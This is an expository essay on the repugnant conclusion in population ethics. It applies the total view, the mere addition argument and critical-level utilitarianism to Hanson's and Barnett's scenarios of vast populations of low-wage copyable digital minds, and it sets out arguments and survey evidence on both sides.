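# The repugnant conclusion and the moral case for vast populations of subsistence digital minds

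## Digital workers, subsistence wages and the repugnant conclusion

The repugnant conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will ever live and who they will be. Roughly, it holds that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be a better outcome than a smaller population whose lives are excellent. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave the claim its name in *Reasons and Persons* because he found it very hard to accept. It is also hard to avoid, because it follows from the simple, popular idea that an outcome is better if it contains more of whatever makes life worth living.

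Parfit did not expect anyone to face such a choice in practice, but people might if minds become cheap to copy. Engineers could make a digital mind, meaning one that runs on computer hardware, by scanning a human brain and running a model of it, or by building one as an AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that once such minds can copy themselves and compete for work, their numbers will explode and their wages will fall until most of them live on very little. He does not regard this as a disaster, because he thinks a vast number of modest lives can add up to something very good.

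### How copying pushes wages down

Hanson supposed that neuroscientists learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, before programmers learn to write human-level intelligence directly. With a good model of each unit and a scan of how the units connect, engineers could run a whole brain as software without understanding how it thinks. He compared this with moving a program to a new kind of computer, which requires knowing the programming language but very little about the program. He called the result an upload and, in later work, an em, short for emulation. An em would respond as the original person would, so it could do that person's job.

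He then considers one em, a contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson first argues that she might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a lawyer's wages, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

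The copy does not need any money of its own at first. If wages are far enough above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of the new hardware, and the copy can repay the loan out of its earnings and still be glad to exist. An em with no savings can therefore multiply for as long as a lender expects to be repaid. If the lawyer does have feelings about copies, and likes their company but dislikes the competition, there will be a lowest expected income at which she agrees to another copy. She keeps copying while wages stay above that level.

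Most ems might find this reasoning repellent and refuse. Hanson thinks this would make little difference, because the argument requires only a few ems who accept it, though enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. A copy needs no childhood or law school, so it adds to the supply of lawyers on the day it starts running, and the wage soon drops to near the lowest that any one competent em lawyer will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs. The profession ends up larger than before, and a large fraction of it consists of copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades that no em has yet learned, because a lender can fund copies who intend to learn the work if the wage covers the cost of learning it.

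Hanson gives several reasons why the shift to ems could be delayed. Early ems would lack good bodies, so he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A workforce of near-identical people might do badly at work that requires creativity. New workers also learn mostly from colleagues, which takes time.

The growth has to stop somewhere, and he describes two possible limits. The first comes from values and is reached when almost no capable em thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, where a lower standard of living would damage ems' productivity so much that they could no longer earn even that lower standard. He concedes that, with human values as they are, the first limit would bind early, since few people who would make productive ems are willing to work at subsistence level.

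He expects values to change. Ems who accept low wages leave many more copies than those who refuse them, and a copy inherits its original's outlook far more faithfully than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the best credit risks. After enough rounds of copying, the population would consist of capable workers "who value life even when life is hard".

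Hanson expects the winners to be the ems who get the highest long-term return on everything they invest in, including leisure, so this selection does not favour misery for its own sake. Rest that keeps a worker productive survives the competition, but spending on "frills" that do not pay for themselves disappears. An em who copies itself wildly just because it likes having many copies also loses out in the long run, since its lineage ends up with less wealth to spend on further copies.

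If values stop the growth, wages settle where even the most willing em thinks one more life like its own is barely worth starting. If subsistence stops it, the ems would have accepted still less, so by their own judgment they are living somewhat above that line. But competition has favoured the ems that judge generously, and how far to trust their judgment is a separate question. Nobody has ever made an em, and the whole argument is deduced from ordinary supply and demand and an analogy with Darwinian evolution.

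### What subsistence means for a program

Subsistence income is the lowest income on which a mind can keep existing and working. For a human it covers food, shelter and some medicine, and for a program it covers, roughly, hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to draw a second productive em into competing for the work. The training cost per copy can become tiny. If training costs a million dollars and there are a million copies, it adds one dollar to the cost of each.

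Poverty of this kind need not involve hunger or illness. An em in a simulated room has no body to feed. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) guessed that ems would spend most of their leisure in comfortable virtual reality and do perhaps four-fifths of their work at virtual desks. They would also work more and sleep less than people do now. He assumed the cost of running an em was roughly proportional to its speed, so a worker no longer in demand could retire at a thousandth of normal speed for about a thousandth of the price.

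Poor ems would spend a large fraction of their time working. A copy whose venture failed might run out of money, and its creditors would then "evict" it from its brain and body, which for that copy looks very much like death. But Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* (2016) that poor ems "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness". The economist Bryan Caplan quoted this passage on Econlib (2016) and replied that it greatly overstates the quality of their lives. Low income is a weaker guide to low welfare for a program than for a human being.

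### The same pressure on AI workers

Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that scanning brains would prove easier than designing intelligence. That premise looks weaker today than it did then, but the wage argument does not depend on it. In his 2012 talk, Hanson derived a population explosion and rapidly falling wages, for humans as well as machines, assuming only a machine that can replace people in most jobs and whose software anyone can copy. He needed brain emulation only for his claims that the workers would remember being human, fall in love and gossip.

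The argument depends on cheap copying and open competition. Hanson said he assumed a market with little regulation because economists predict such markets best, and that he was not ruling out regulation or concentrated power. The argument would fail if a law capped copying or a cartel enforced a cap. Hanson had already noted in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep prices up.

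The contract lawyer asked herself whether her copy would be glad to exist. The owner of an AI worker can skip that question and run another copy whenever its output would cover its running costs. The limit set by values then disappears, leaving only the limit set by subsistence. Hanson said that most of his predictions hold whether copies start out with a gift of resources, in debt or as slaves. That may be true of wages and numbers, but it is less obviously true of welfare, because the original's decision was the only step at which anyone asked whether the copy's life would be worth living.

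A more recent treatment comes from Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Barnett is concerned with human wages after artificial general intelligence, by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard textbook function for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and sum to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds, which is

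wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L rises if everything else stays the same. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, for example, a thousandfold increase in workers with no new capital raises output about 63-fold and cuts the wage to about a sixteenth of what it was. Hanson predicted this combination of much greater total wealth and much lower wages. Barnett thinks the case is realistic because AI workers can multiply at least as fast as factories can produce hardware, while doubling something like the American railway network would take extensive planning and slow permitting.

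One reply is that AI workers would also build factories. If labour and capital grow together and their exponents sum to 1, the wage does not fall. Barnett therefore adds land, which stands for any input that investment cannot increase. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage. Wages in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution followed the same pattern, which economists call Malthusian after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

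Better technology pushes the other way by raising A, and here Barnett is more cautious than Hanson. He thinks innovation could plausibly maintain or even raise wages for many years after AI workers become common. But he is pessimistic about the long run, because he concludes that innovation must eventually slow down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding workers to the same land and energy lowers pay. In a purely human economy, wages stop falling at human subsistence, because below that level workers die and labour becomes scarce. With AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of the energy an AI uses, which could be far lower.

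Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are one analyst's guesses, and he grants that the argument is not airtight. He also warns that wages are not the same as welfare, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity. Hanson makes the same point about people who own land, shares or machines. Caplan's slogan for it, in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who held that growing populations make people richer. So even if the mechanism works as described, biological humans may do well, and the moral puzzle concerns the digital workers.

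### Welfare, totals and Parfit's conclusion

The moral arguments about vast digital populations all rest on the disputed assumption that digital minds have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them, whether because they are conscious or for some other reason. Hanson expected some people to doubt that an upload would feel anything, and Caplan wrote in Bet On It that robots without mental states would no more consume wages than his toaster eats bread. If the doubters are right, even a vast population of digital workers would include nobody whose life could be good or bad, and the puzzle would not arise.

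Given that assumption, philosophers use a number, called the welfare level, to represent how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. A life at zero is neutral, neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life barely worth living is just above zero, and a life below zero is worse for the one who lives it than no life at all. Nobody knows how to measure welfare precisely, and Parfit himself believed that lives can be compared only roughly, but the numbers help show the structure of an argument.

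A population axiology is a theory for ranking outcomes that differ in how many individuals exist or which ones. In her survey *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that these outcomes cover the whole of history and everyone who is ever born, and that authors usually hold other values fixed, such as whether people get what they deserve. The ranking concerns which outcome is better, and what anyone has a duty to do about it is a separate question. Parfit illustrates the difference with the Lisbon earthquake. It would be better if the earthquake had never happened, though nobody did anything wrong.

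The simplest population axiology is the total view, which Greaves calls totalism and Parfit calls the Impersonal Total Principle. On this view the outcome with the larger sum of welfare is better. If n individuals ever live, with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, the value of the outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

or, equally, the number of individuals multiplied by their average welfare. A new life with positive welfare always raises the sum, if nobody else loses by it. The sum makes sense only once the scale has a zero point, as Greaves points out, and theorists usually put the zero where life becomes worth living.

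Parfit reached his conclusion by comparing larger and larger populations. In outcome A, everyone has an excellent life. Outcome B has twice as many people, and their lives are worse, but still more than half as good as those in A. The total is therefore greater in B, just as two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle. Repeating this step enough times leads to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit likened Z to a heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop but together hold more milk than any other arrangement.

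Parfit claims that, for any possible population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, the total view implies that there must be "some much larger imaginable population" whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living". If ten billion people each have welfare +100, their total is one trillion, so any population of more than one trillion lives at +1 is better on this view. Making the first population happier only raises the number of lives needed. At +1,000 each, the larger population would need more than ten trillion.

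Two details matter for digital minds. First, the condition that other things are equal isolates the trade-off between quality and quantity, while allowing that Z might be worse in some separate way, such as by being unjust. Second, a life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies just outweigh its agonies, or because it is painless but drab. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, asked readers to picture the drab kind, in which nobody ever suffers but "all they have is muzak and potatoes". A program that works long hours and never falls ill fits that picture fairly well, though some ems might have livelier lives.

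Parfit thought that the choice between A and Z could not arise in practice. People need a great deal of food, housing and care before their lives become worth living, so dividing a fixed stock of resources among a vast population would use up most of it just bringing people to that point. He called this impossibility "merely technical" and held that the example was still a fair test of moral principles. Digital minds, which need only hardware, power and cooling, might remove this obstacle if their running costs fall low enough.

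### The crowded future and the sparse future

Suppose that the same resources could support either of two populations of digital minds. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Crowded future | Sparse future |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Welfare of each | +1 | +100 |
| Sum of welfare | +10 trillion | +5 trillion |

The humans alive today fare equally well in both futures, so any difference in value must come from the digital minds. On the total view, the crowded future is better because its total welfare is twice as large. Many people would still choose the sparse future without hesitation, for the same reason they would choose A over Z.

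Hanson's mechanism tends to produce the crowded future. In an open market, a population of fifty billion well-paid digital minds would grow, because a few of them would accept slightly lower pay in order to make copies, and the copying would continue from there. The sparse future requires something that limits copying, such as a law, an agreement among the minds or a monopoly over the hardware.

The total view's ranking also depends on how many resources each mind is assumed to need. The crowded future has 200 times as many minds, so each must run on a two-hundredth of the resources that a mind in the sparse future uses, while having a hundredth of the welfare. If a mind at +1 instead used a fiftieth of the resources of a mind at +100, the same resources would support only 2.5 trillion of them. Their total welfare would be +2.5 trillion, which is less than the sparse future's total, so the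 total view would favour the sparse future. The ranking depends just as much on where the zero point of welfare lies. If every life in both futures is one point worse than assumed, the crowded future loses all of its value, while the sparse future loses a hundredth.

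## The case for the crowded future on the total view

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* as a forecast and said little in it about whether the future he described would be good. He gave more of his moral view after the bioethicist James Hughes, in a 2004 book, attacked the essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes (2007) argued about it by email and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

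The exchange was mostly about regulation and redistribution, but Hanson remarked in passing that creatures who might exist should count in our moral reasoning. Hughes replied that we should want the greatest happiness for whoever will exist, but have no obligation to bring anyone into existence. He then asked whether the essay, read as advice, amounted to the repugnant conclusion.

Hanson answered that creating beings with lives worth living "should count as a moral good thing", just as he appreciates having been created himself. He wrote that the repugnant conclusion "has never seemed repugnant to me" and agreed that uploads are a concrete application of it.

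If Hanson is right, there is a moral objection to high wages for uploads, because a law that raised wages far above running costs would prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing. He pointed out that, in dollar terms, the uploads who never exist are the poorest group of all.

Hanson thought the good of creating lives weighs against policies that raise wages, but that it "need not be decisive", and he didn't think anyone should feel very confident about such opinions. He also called his essay "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis", meaning that he was trying to predict what would happen and made only limited comments on what people should do. Hughes still doubted that an essay which passed over so many political alternatives could be neutral, but he accepted Hanson's word about his purpose. Hanson's position is therefore weaker than the total view. He holds that extra lives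 worth living are a reason in favour of an outcome, but he doesn't commit himself to adding up welfare and picking the largest sum.

He made a related argument about living people on his blog in 2009, asking why so many rich people are horrified by a vast future of poor ones. He agreed that it would be better if the poor were rich, but could not see why it would be better if they had never existed. Most of them would rather exist than not, and lives so bad that people would rather be dead have been rare. In another post, *Hatin' On Farmers*, he objected to a writer's pity for ordinary Romans, who had pain, hunger and sickness but "mostly lives worth living". According to *The Age of Em*, poor ems would escape hunger and sickness, so their lives might more easily be worth living.

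At most this shows that a hard life can be above zero. Someone could accept this and still think a few excellent lives are better than any number of hard ones. The case against that view comes from general arguments in population ethics, the best known of which Parfit discovered, though he disliked its conclusion.

### The mere addition paradox

Population A has ten billion people at welfare +100. A+ has the same ten billion, still at +100, and ten billion more at +40, perhaps on a continent unknown to the first group. In B, all twenty billion live at +80.

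A+ seems no worse than A, because nobody has lost anything and the extra people have lives that are well worth living. B seems better than A+, because the worse-off half gain 40 points each, the better-off half lose only 20, and the inequality disappears. So B should be no worse than A. But many people who compare A and B directly think B is worse, since everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. These judgments can't all be true, which is why Parfit called the problem a paradox.

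The same moves can be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about ten quadrillion people at just over +1, and no single round seemed to make things worse.

In 2002, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö used this sequence to defend the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit never did. In his version, restated in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2020), existing people become better off when the new ones arrive. He answers an egalitarian who dislikes the resulting inequality by arguing that the newcomers have no complaint, because they would not otherwise have existed.

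Making the original people better off also closes a gap in the argument. Parfit thought that A and A+ might not be precisely comparable, in which case A+ could be not worse than A without being better or equally good. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, avoids this problem by making A+ definitely better than A. He begins with a million people at +100, raises them to +101 while adding 99 million people at +1, and then puts all 100 million at +3.

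He needs three principles:

- **Benign addition:** an outcome improves if everyone in it becomes better off and some new people with worthwhile lives also exist.
- **Levelling:** if two outcomes contain the same people, and one of them has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.
- **Transitivity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

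The same argument takes us from the sparse future to the crowded one, by way of an outcome in between.

| | Sparse future | Middle outcome | Crowded future |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 billion minds | +100 each | +101 each | +1 each |
| Other 9.95 trillion minds | do not exist | +0.4 each | +1 each |
| Sum of welfare | +5 trillion | +9.03 trillion | +10 trillion |

Benign addition implies that the middle outcome is better than the sparse future, and levelling implies that the crowded future is better than the middle outcome. By transitivity, the crowded future is better than the sparse one. The argument only ranks outcomes by how good they are, so it does not depend on whether anyone has the resources to bring about the middle outcome.

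### Which step each opponent must reject

The three principles together entail the conclusion, so anyone who prefers the sparse future has to give up at least one of them.

| View | Main idea | Principle it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | Higher average welfare is better | Benign addition, because the new minds pull the average down |
| Critical-level view | A new life is a gain only above a bar set higher than zero | Benign addition, because +0.4 is below the bar |
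| Variable-value view | Extra lives add less value as the population grows | Benign addition, in most versions |
| Perfectionism | Nothing makes up for the loss of the best things in life | Levelling, because the first 50 billion lose those things |
| Person-affecting view | An outcome is better only if it is better for someone | Transitivity |
| Lexical view | No amount of mild pleasure is as good as a spell of intense pleasure | Transitivity |

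On the person-affecting view, the ranking of the three outcomes is circular. The middle outcome is better than the sparse future for the first 50 billion minds, and nobody is worse off. The crowded future is arguably better than the middle outcome, since the same minds exist in both and their gains add up to more than their losses. But the sparse future is better than the crowded one for the first 50 billion, and the others have no welfare in the sparse future to compare with their welfare in the crowded one.

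Huemer defends benign addition by asking what the people in it would want. The first 50 billion would prefer the middle outcome because it gives them an extra point. He thinks the added people would also prefer it, because they would rather live at a low positive level than not live at all. Even someone who refuses to count the added people's interests should agree that the middle outcome is better, since everyone who exists either way gains.

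He offers two arguments for transitivity. First, somebody who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started with less money. Second, suppose that four unrelated things form a circle, with W better than X, X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than W. Then W and Y together are better than X and Z together, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But X and Z together are also better than W and Y together, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Each pair would be better than the other, which is absurd.

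In this case, levelling means that fifty billion minds lose 100 points each so that 9.95 trillion others can gain 0.6 each, which is harder to accept than the principle stated in general. Critics who deny that tiny gains to many can outweigh huge losses to a few have reason to reject the principle here, whatever they think about equality. The gradual version is harder for them to reject. In each of its twenty rounds, the better-off lose a fifth of their welfare and an equal number of worse-off people gain twice what the better-off lose. A critic has to say which round makes things worse, or deny that twenty improvements in a row add up to an improvement.

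### Further reasons to count every life

Huemer thinks the conclusion would still stand if this argument failed. One of his other arguments trades the intensity of pleasure against its duration, and then against the number of people who enjoy it. Suppose someone enjoys a music video and a sandwich at the same time, and each raises their welfare by 10 points for five minutes. They get five minutes at +20. If they enjoyed one after the other, they would get ten minutes at +10, and Huemer sees no reason why that would be worse. From an impartial point of view, it also shouldn't matter whether one person has both pleasures or two people have one each. So doubling the number of people while halving their welfare doesn't make things worse. On this reckoning, 50 billion lives at +100 are no better than five trillion at +1, so the crowded future, with twice that many, is better.

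The weak point is the step from one person to two. Huemer accepts that Sue existing for five minutes, followed by a new person, Mary, for another five, is just as good as Sue existing for all ten. Many people will think Sue's disappearance is a loss that Mary's arrival does not make up for.

Huemer also argues that worthwhile lives are good and that more of a good thing is better. The usual objection is that most goods matter less as we get more of them. A hundred dollars does a lot for someone with nothing and very little for a millionaire. Huemer replies that money behaves like this because it is useful for producing welfare, and each extra dollar produces less of it. Welfare isn't useful for producing welfare, so this explanation cannot apply to it.

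Huemer adds a case about unhappy lives. Most people think that creating one slightly unhappy person along with a million happy ones would not be bad. They also think that each additional unhappy life is just as bad as the one before, however many there are already. Suppose that each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, and that the total value of happy lives can never pass some limit. Then if we keep creating people in the same proportions, the bad will eventually outweigh the good. Huemer finds this absurd and concludes that the value of additional happy lives does not diminish either.

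Huemer does not think the total view requires humans to multiply without limit. Crowding and shortages lower average welfare as a human population grows, so total welfare peaks at a moderate population size, long before everyone lives in cramped rooms at subsistence level. The crowded future escapes this limit only because digital minds are assumed to need very little.

### Why the intuition might mislead

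Huemer and Tännsjö both try to explain why the repugnant conclusion, if right, looks wrong to so many people. Their first explanation is self-interest. When we compare a world of excellent lives with a world of modest ones, we easily slip into asking which we would rather live in. That question ignores how many people each world contains, and the dispute is over how much that number matters.

Tännsjö proposed a fairer way to pose the choice between the two futures. The sparse future has room for only one in 200 of the minds that the crowded future contains, so the choice is between a one-in-200 chance of a life at +100, with no life otherwise, and the certainty of a life at +1. The expected welfare is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. This supports the crowded future only if missing out on life counts as a loss, which Hughes and other critics would deny.

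Large numbers are another source of error. Most of us feel much the same about a million years of some pleasure as about a billion, though a billion is a thousand times longer. So when we picture the crowded future, we notice the low welfare of each mind but hardly take in how many minds there are. We are also bad at judging how small amounts add up. Huemer asks how thick a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be after fifty folds. Most people guess less than a hundred feet, but the answer is about 18 million miles.

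He thinks our view of pleasure within a single life changes once we can grasp the quantities. Many people say that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. But a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy, and we can more or less imagine both lengths of time.

Finally, we may picture lives barely worth living as worse than they are. A life has many good and bad parts, and Huemer doubts that we can reliably tell a life at −1 from a life at +2 by imagining it. If we picture a dull life, we may also react to how bored we would be, although the person living it might not be bored. Tännsjö suggests that many ordinary lives may come to about +1. If so, the outcome would be full of lives like ours, which is much less alarming than the name "repugnant conclusion" implies.

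But if nobody can tell a life at −1 from one at +2, defenders of the total view can't be sure that the minds in the crowded future would have lives worth living. They often say that a minimally good life is quite good by present standards, and opponents often deny this. In *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, Cowie argues that many claims on both sides are poorly founded, because we don't have a clear enough sense of what such a life is like.

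### Parfit's resistance

Parfit resisted these arguments. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* he asked why it is so hard to believe that Z, the vast population of lives barely worth living, would be better than ten billion excellent lives. His two reasons were that lives in Z are barely worth living and that most of the good things in life have disappeared.

He then imagined a Z in which the best things survive but are spread very thinly, so that each person has one of the best experiences once and otherwise lives on muzak and potatoes. He still found it hard to believe that this would be better than ten billion excellent lives, but he thought the belief "less repugnant". In a 2016 paper he again focused on the drab kind of life.

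Tännsjö takes this as close to an admission that numbers are not the problem. Parfit objects to the loss of things like Mozart, and we could object to that in a small population too. To separate the two worries, Tännsjö imagines an A world of ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or anxious and that each accumulate 1,000 units of happiness over eighty years. His Z world contains billions of billions of ordinary people who are asleep for a third of their lives, depressed for another third and quite happy for the rest, and who each end up with a total of +1 unit. He doubts that anybody finds it repugnant to prefer the people. Since preferring them is a case of the repugnant conclusion, he infers that the conclusion is not repugnant in itself.

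That reply only partly succeeds. The total view has to be right in every case, so one excellent population that no number of drab lives could outweigh would refute it. Tännsjö acknowledges this logical point but treats it as separate from the feeling of repugnance. He also suggests that a total theory could give extra weight to higher pleasures. Outweighing the excellent lives would then take far more drab ones, but some number would still be enough. Parfit instead proposes that no quantity of lesser goods can match the value of the best things in life.

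The details do matter, as the whales and Parfit's remark about thinly spread goods show. On his account, a crowded future in which digital minds have friends, music and some interesting work would be easier to accept than one in which they have only dull work and mild contentment, even if every mind is at +1 in both.

### What people say in surveys

Most of these arguments appeal to what "we" find plausible, and the evidence for that is usually what philosophers find plausible. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied the views of the public in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Three experiments examined how people weigh happiness against suffering, two examined their views on creating new people, and four examined how they weigh total against average welfare.

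Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which supports Hanson's starting point more than Hughes's. They also judged a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones.

Participants favoured populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare. They cared so much about the average that they even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised it. For example, adding a person at −90 to ten people at −100 raises the average but increases the total suffering. Participants' preference for the better total grew stronger when the experimenters prompted them to reflect.

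Defenders of the total view can take some comfort from the fact that reflection moved people toward it. But valuing both total and average welfare does not settle the choice between the two futures, since each is better on one measure.

Earlier surveys that Caviola and colleagues describe are less favourable to the total view. The economist Dean Spears asked people to rank populations of ten billion and of "many more", and only 46% thought the larger population was better when everyone in both had an excellent life. In a study by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, the vast majority preferred one person at the top of a five-point happiness scale to fifteen people at the bottom. The scale's lowest point was "very sad", however, so participants may have thought those fifteen lives were not worth living, in which case their preference was not a rejection of the repugnant conclusion.

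The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, reports in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that participants asked about creating a new world wanted, on average, roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one. A few people who demand enormous ratios can pull up such an average. Taken at face value, though, it means that the average participant would not create the crowded future if even 2% of its minds had lives below zero.

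The evidence is still thin. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews, called it "a strong start" that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. One evaluator expected the answers to depend heavily on which options people see.

### How much the feeling of repugnance should count

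Critics of the total view can say that repugnance is evidence against it. Huemer can't reject this outright, because he gives intuitions some initial weight and relies on them for his three principles. If intuition supports the principles, it also supports the judgment that the sparse future is better. A critic can therefore start from that judgment and conclude that one of the principles must be false, even without knowing which. Similarly, hardly anyone who fails to find the mistake in Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible stops believing in motion.

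Huemer agrees that this is sometimes reasonable. He thinks an intuition should give way when it conflicts with firmer ones, when known biases could have produced it, when several independent arguments go against it, and when no good theory supports it but a simple theory supports the opposite view. He thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion meets all four conditions. But if a critical-level view or a quality-first view turns out to be defensible, the intuition has the theoretical support that he says it lacks.

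Explaining our intuition against Z as a bias also gives only partial support to the crowded future. Tännsjö concedes that people who stop finding Z worse than A do not usually start to find it better. Those who believe it is better probably reached that view through a theory. So doubts about our intuitions may remove an objection to the crowded future, but the positive case for it rests on arguments like mere addition.

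Twenty-nine philosophers and economists agreed in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) that a theory of population ethics is not inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion. Tännsjö and Greaves were among those who signed.

If Zuber and colleagues are right, a critic cannot refute the total view just by pointing out that it implies the crowded future is better. The critic has to offer a theory that does better overall. But Zuber and colleagues did not claim that the repugnant conclusion is true, that the total view is correct, or that the intuition against the conclusion counts for nothing. Someone could sign their statement, prefer the sparse future and regard the total view's verdict as a mark against that view, while thinking that every alternative has worse problems. The statement also records only the opinions of people who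 were willing to sign, so it is not a survey of the field.

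## Critical levels: a new life must clear a higher bar to count as a gain

A critical-level view rejects the first step of the mere addition argument because the added minds, at +0.4 each, fall below a fixed bar, c, set above zero. A life between zero and c is worth living for the one who lives it, but adding it makes the outcome worse.

The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, defend this view under the name critical-level utilitarianism. They subtract c from everyone's welfare before adding up:

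V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Under critical-level utilitarianism, a population's value is its average welfare minus the critical level c, multiplied by the number of individuals. If c is zero, this is the total view.

John Broome defends essentially the same rule in *The Standardized Total Principle* (2004), a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*. He regards it as total utilitarianism, properly understood. Adding up welfare requires choosing a level to measure it from, and Broome uses the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome puts this level above that of a life that is neutral throughout for the person living it.

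### How small a bar changes the verdict

The table gives the value of the digital minds in each future at several levels of c.

| c | Crowded future | Sparse future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 trillion | +5 trillion |
| 0.5 | +5 trillion | +4.975 trillion |
| 1 | 0 | +4.95 trillion |
| 5 | −40 trillion | +4.75 trillion |

At c = 5, the sparse future is far better, and the crowded future is worse than having no digital minds at all. The crowded future has 5 trillion more units of welfare than the sparse one but 9.95 trillion more lives, so each extra life adds only about half a unit on average. The sparse future therefore ranks higher whenever c is above roughly 0.5, which is a very low bar on a scale where an excellent life is +100.

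Adding more minds would not help the crowded future much. With 100 trillion minds at +1, the ranking would flip at a critical level, c, of about 0.95. Once c reaches 1, no number of minds at +1 adds any value.

The critical level also explains where the arguments for the crowded future go wrong. At c = 5, the middle outcome in the mere addition argument is worth about −41 trillion, so moving to it from the sparse future makes things far worse. Huemer's claim that Sue living for five minutes and then Mary for five is as good as Sue living for ten also fails, because the critical level is subtracted once for each life.

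Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, studied how many people should share a fixed stock of a resource, and noted that a higher critical level makes the best population smaller. Suppose the resource is hardware, and a mind with x units of it has welfare 20√x − 10. On the total view, the best plan gives each mind one unit and welfare of +10. With a critical level of 5, the best plan gives each mind 2.25 units. Each mind's welfare doubles to +20, and the population falls by more than half. With a critical level of 10, each mind gets four units and has welfare of +30, and the population is a quarter of what the total view recommends.

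### What could justify a bar

Blackorby and colleagues begin with an example from Parfit. A single parent has a disabled child. If she spends her resources on that child, she has welfare +6 and the child has +5. If she instead has a second child and spends them there, she has +6, the first child 0 and the second +6. The total view favours having the second child, by 12 to 11, and many people think this is wrong. A critical-level view favours helping the first child whenever c is above 1. At c = 2, subtracting c for each person leaves a total of 7 for helping the first child and 6 for having the second.

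They then add Euclid, who is long dead and whose life was equally good in both outcomes. On the average view, his welfare affects what the parent should prefer. If Euclid's life was at +4, helping the first child gives the higher average, but if it was at −10, having the second child does. Blackorby and colleagues think Euclid should be irrelevant. They require that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare, or even the existence, of people who are equally well off in both.

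This condition, which they call existence independence, keeps the bar fixed. Suppose that adding a life at level c to some population leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. The existing people are unaffected, so by this condition they cannot matter to the comparison, and adding a life at c must be neutral whatever the rest of the population is like. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given a few basic conditions, only critical-level views satisfy existence independence, though some of these views give extra weight to the badly off. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), by the same three economists, uses a related condition about the welfare of the dead.

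The condition has a practical advantage. Blackorby and colleagues imagine space colonists who have permanently lost contact with Earth. If the condition holds, the colonists can rank their options without knowing how many people live on Earth or how happy they are. The same would apply to digital minds spread over many distant places.

But existence independence doesn't show that the bar is above zero, because the total view satisfies it too. Blackorby and colleagues raise the bar to avoid the repugnant conclusion. That reason won't persuade Huemer or Tännsjö, who accept the conclusion.

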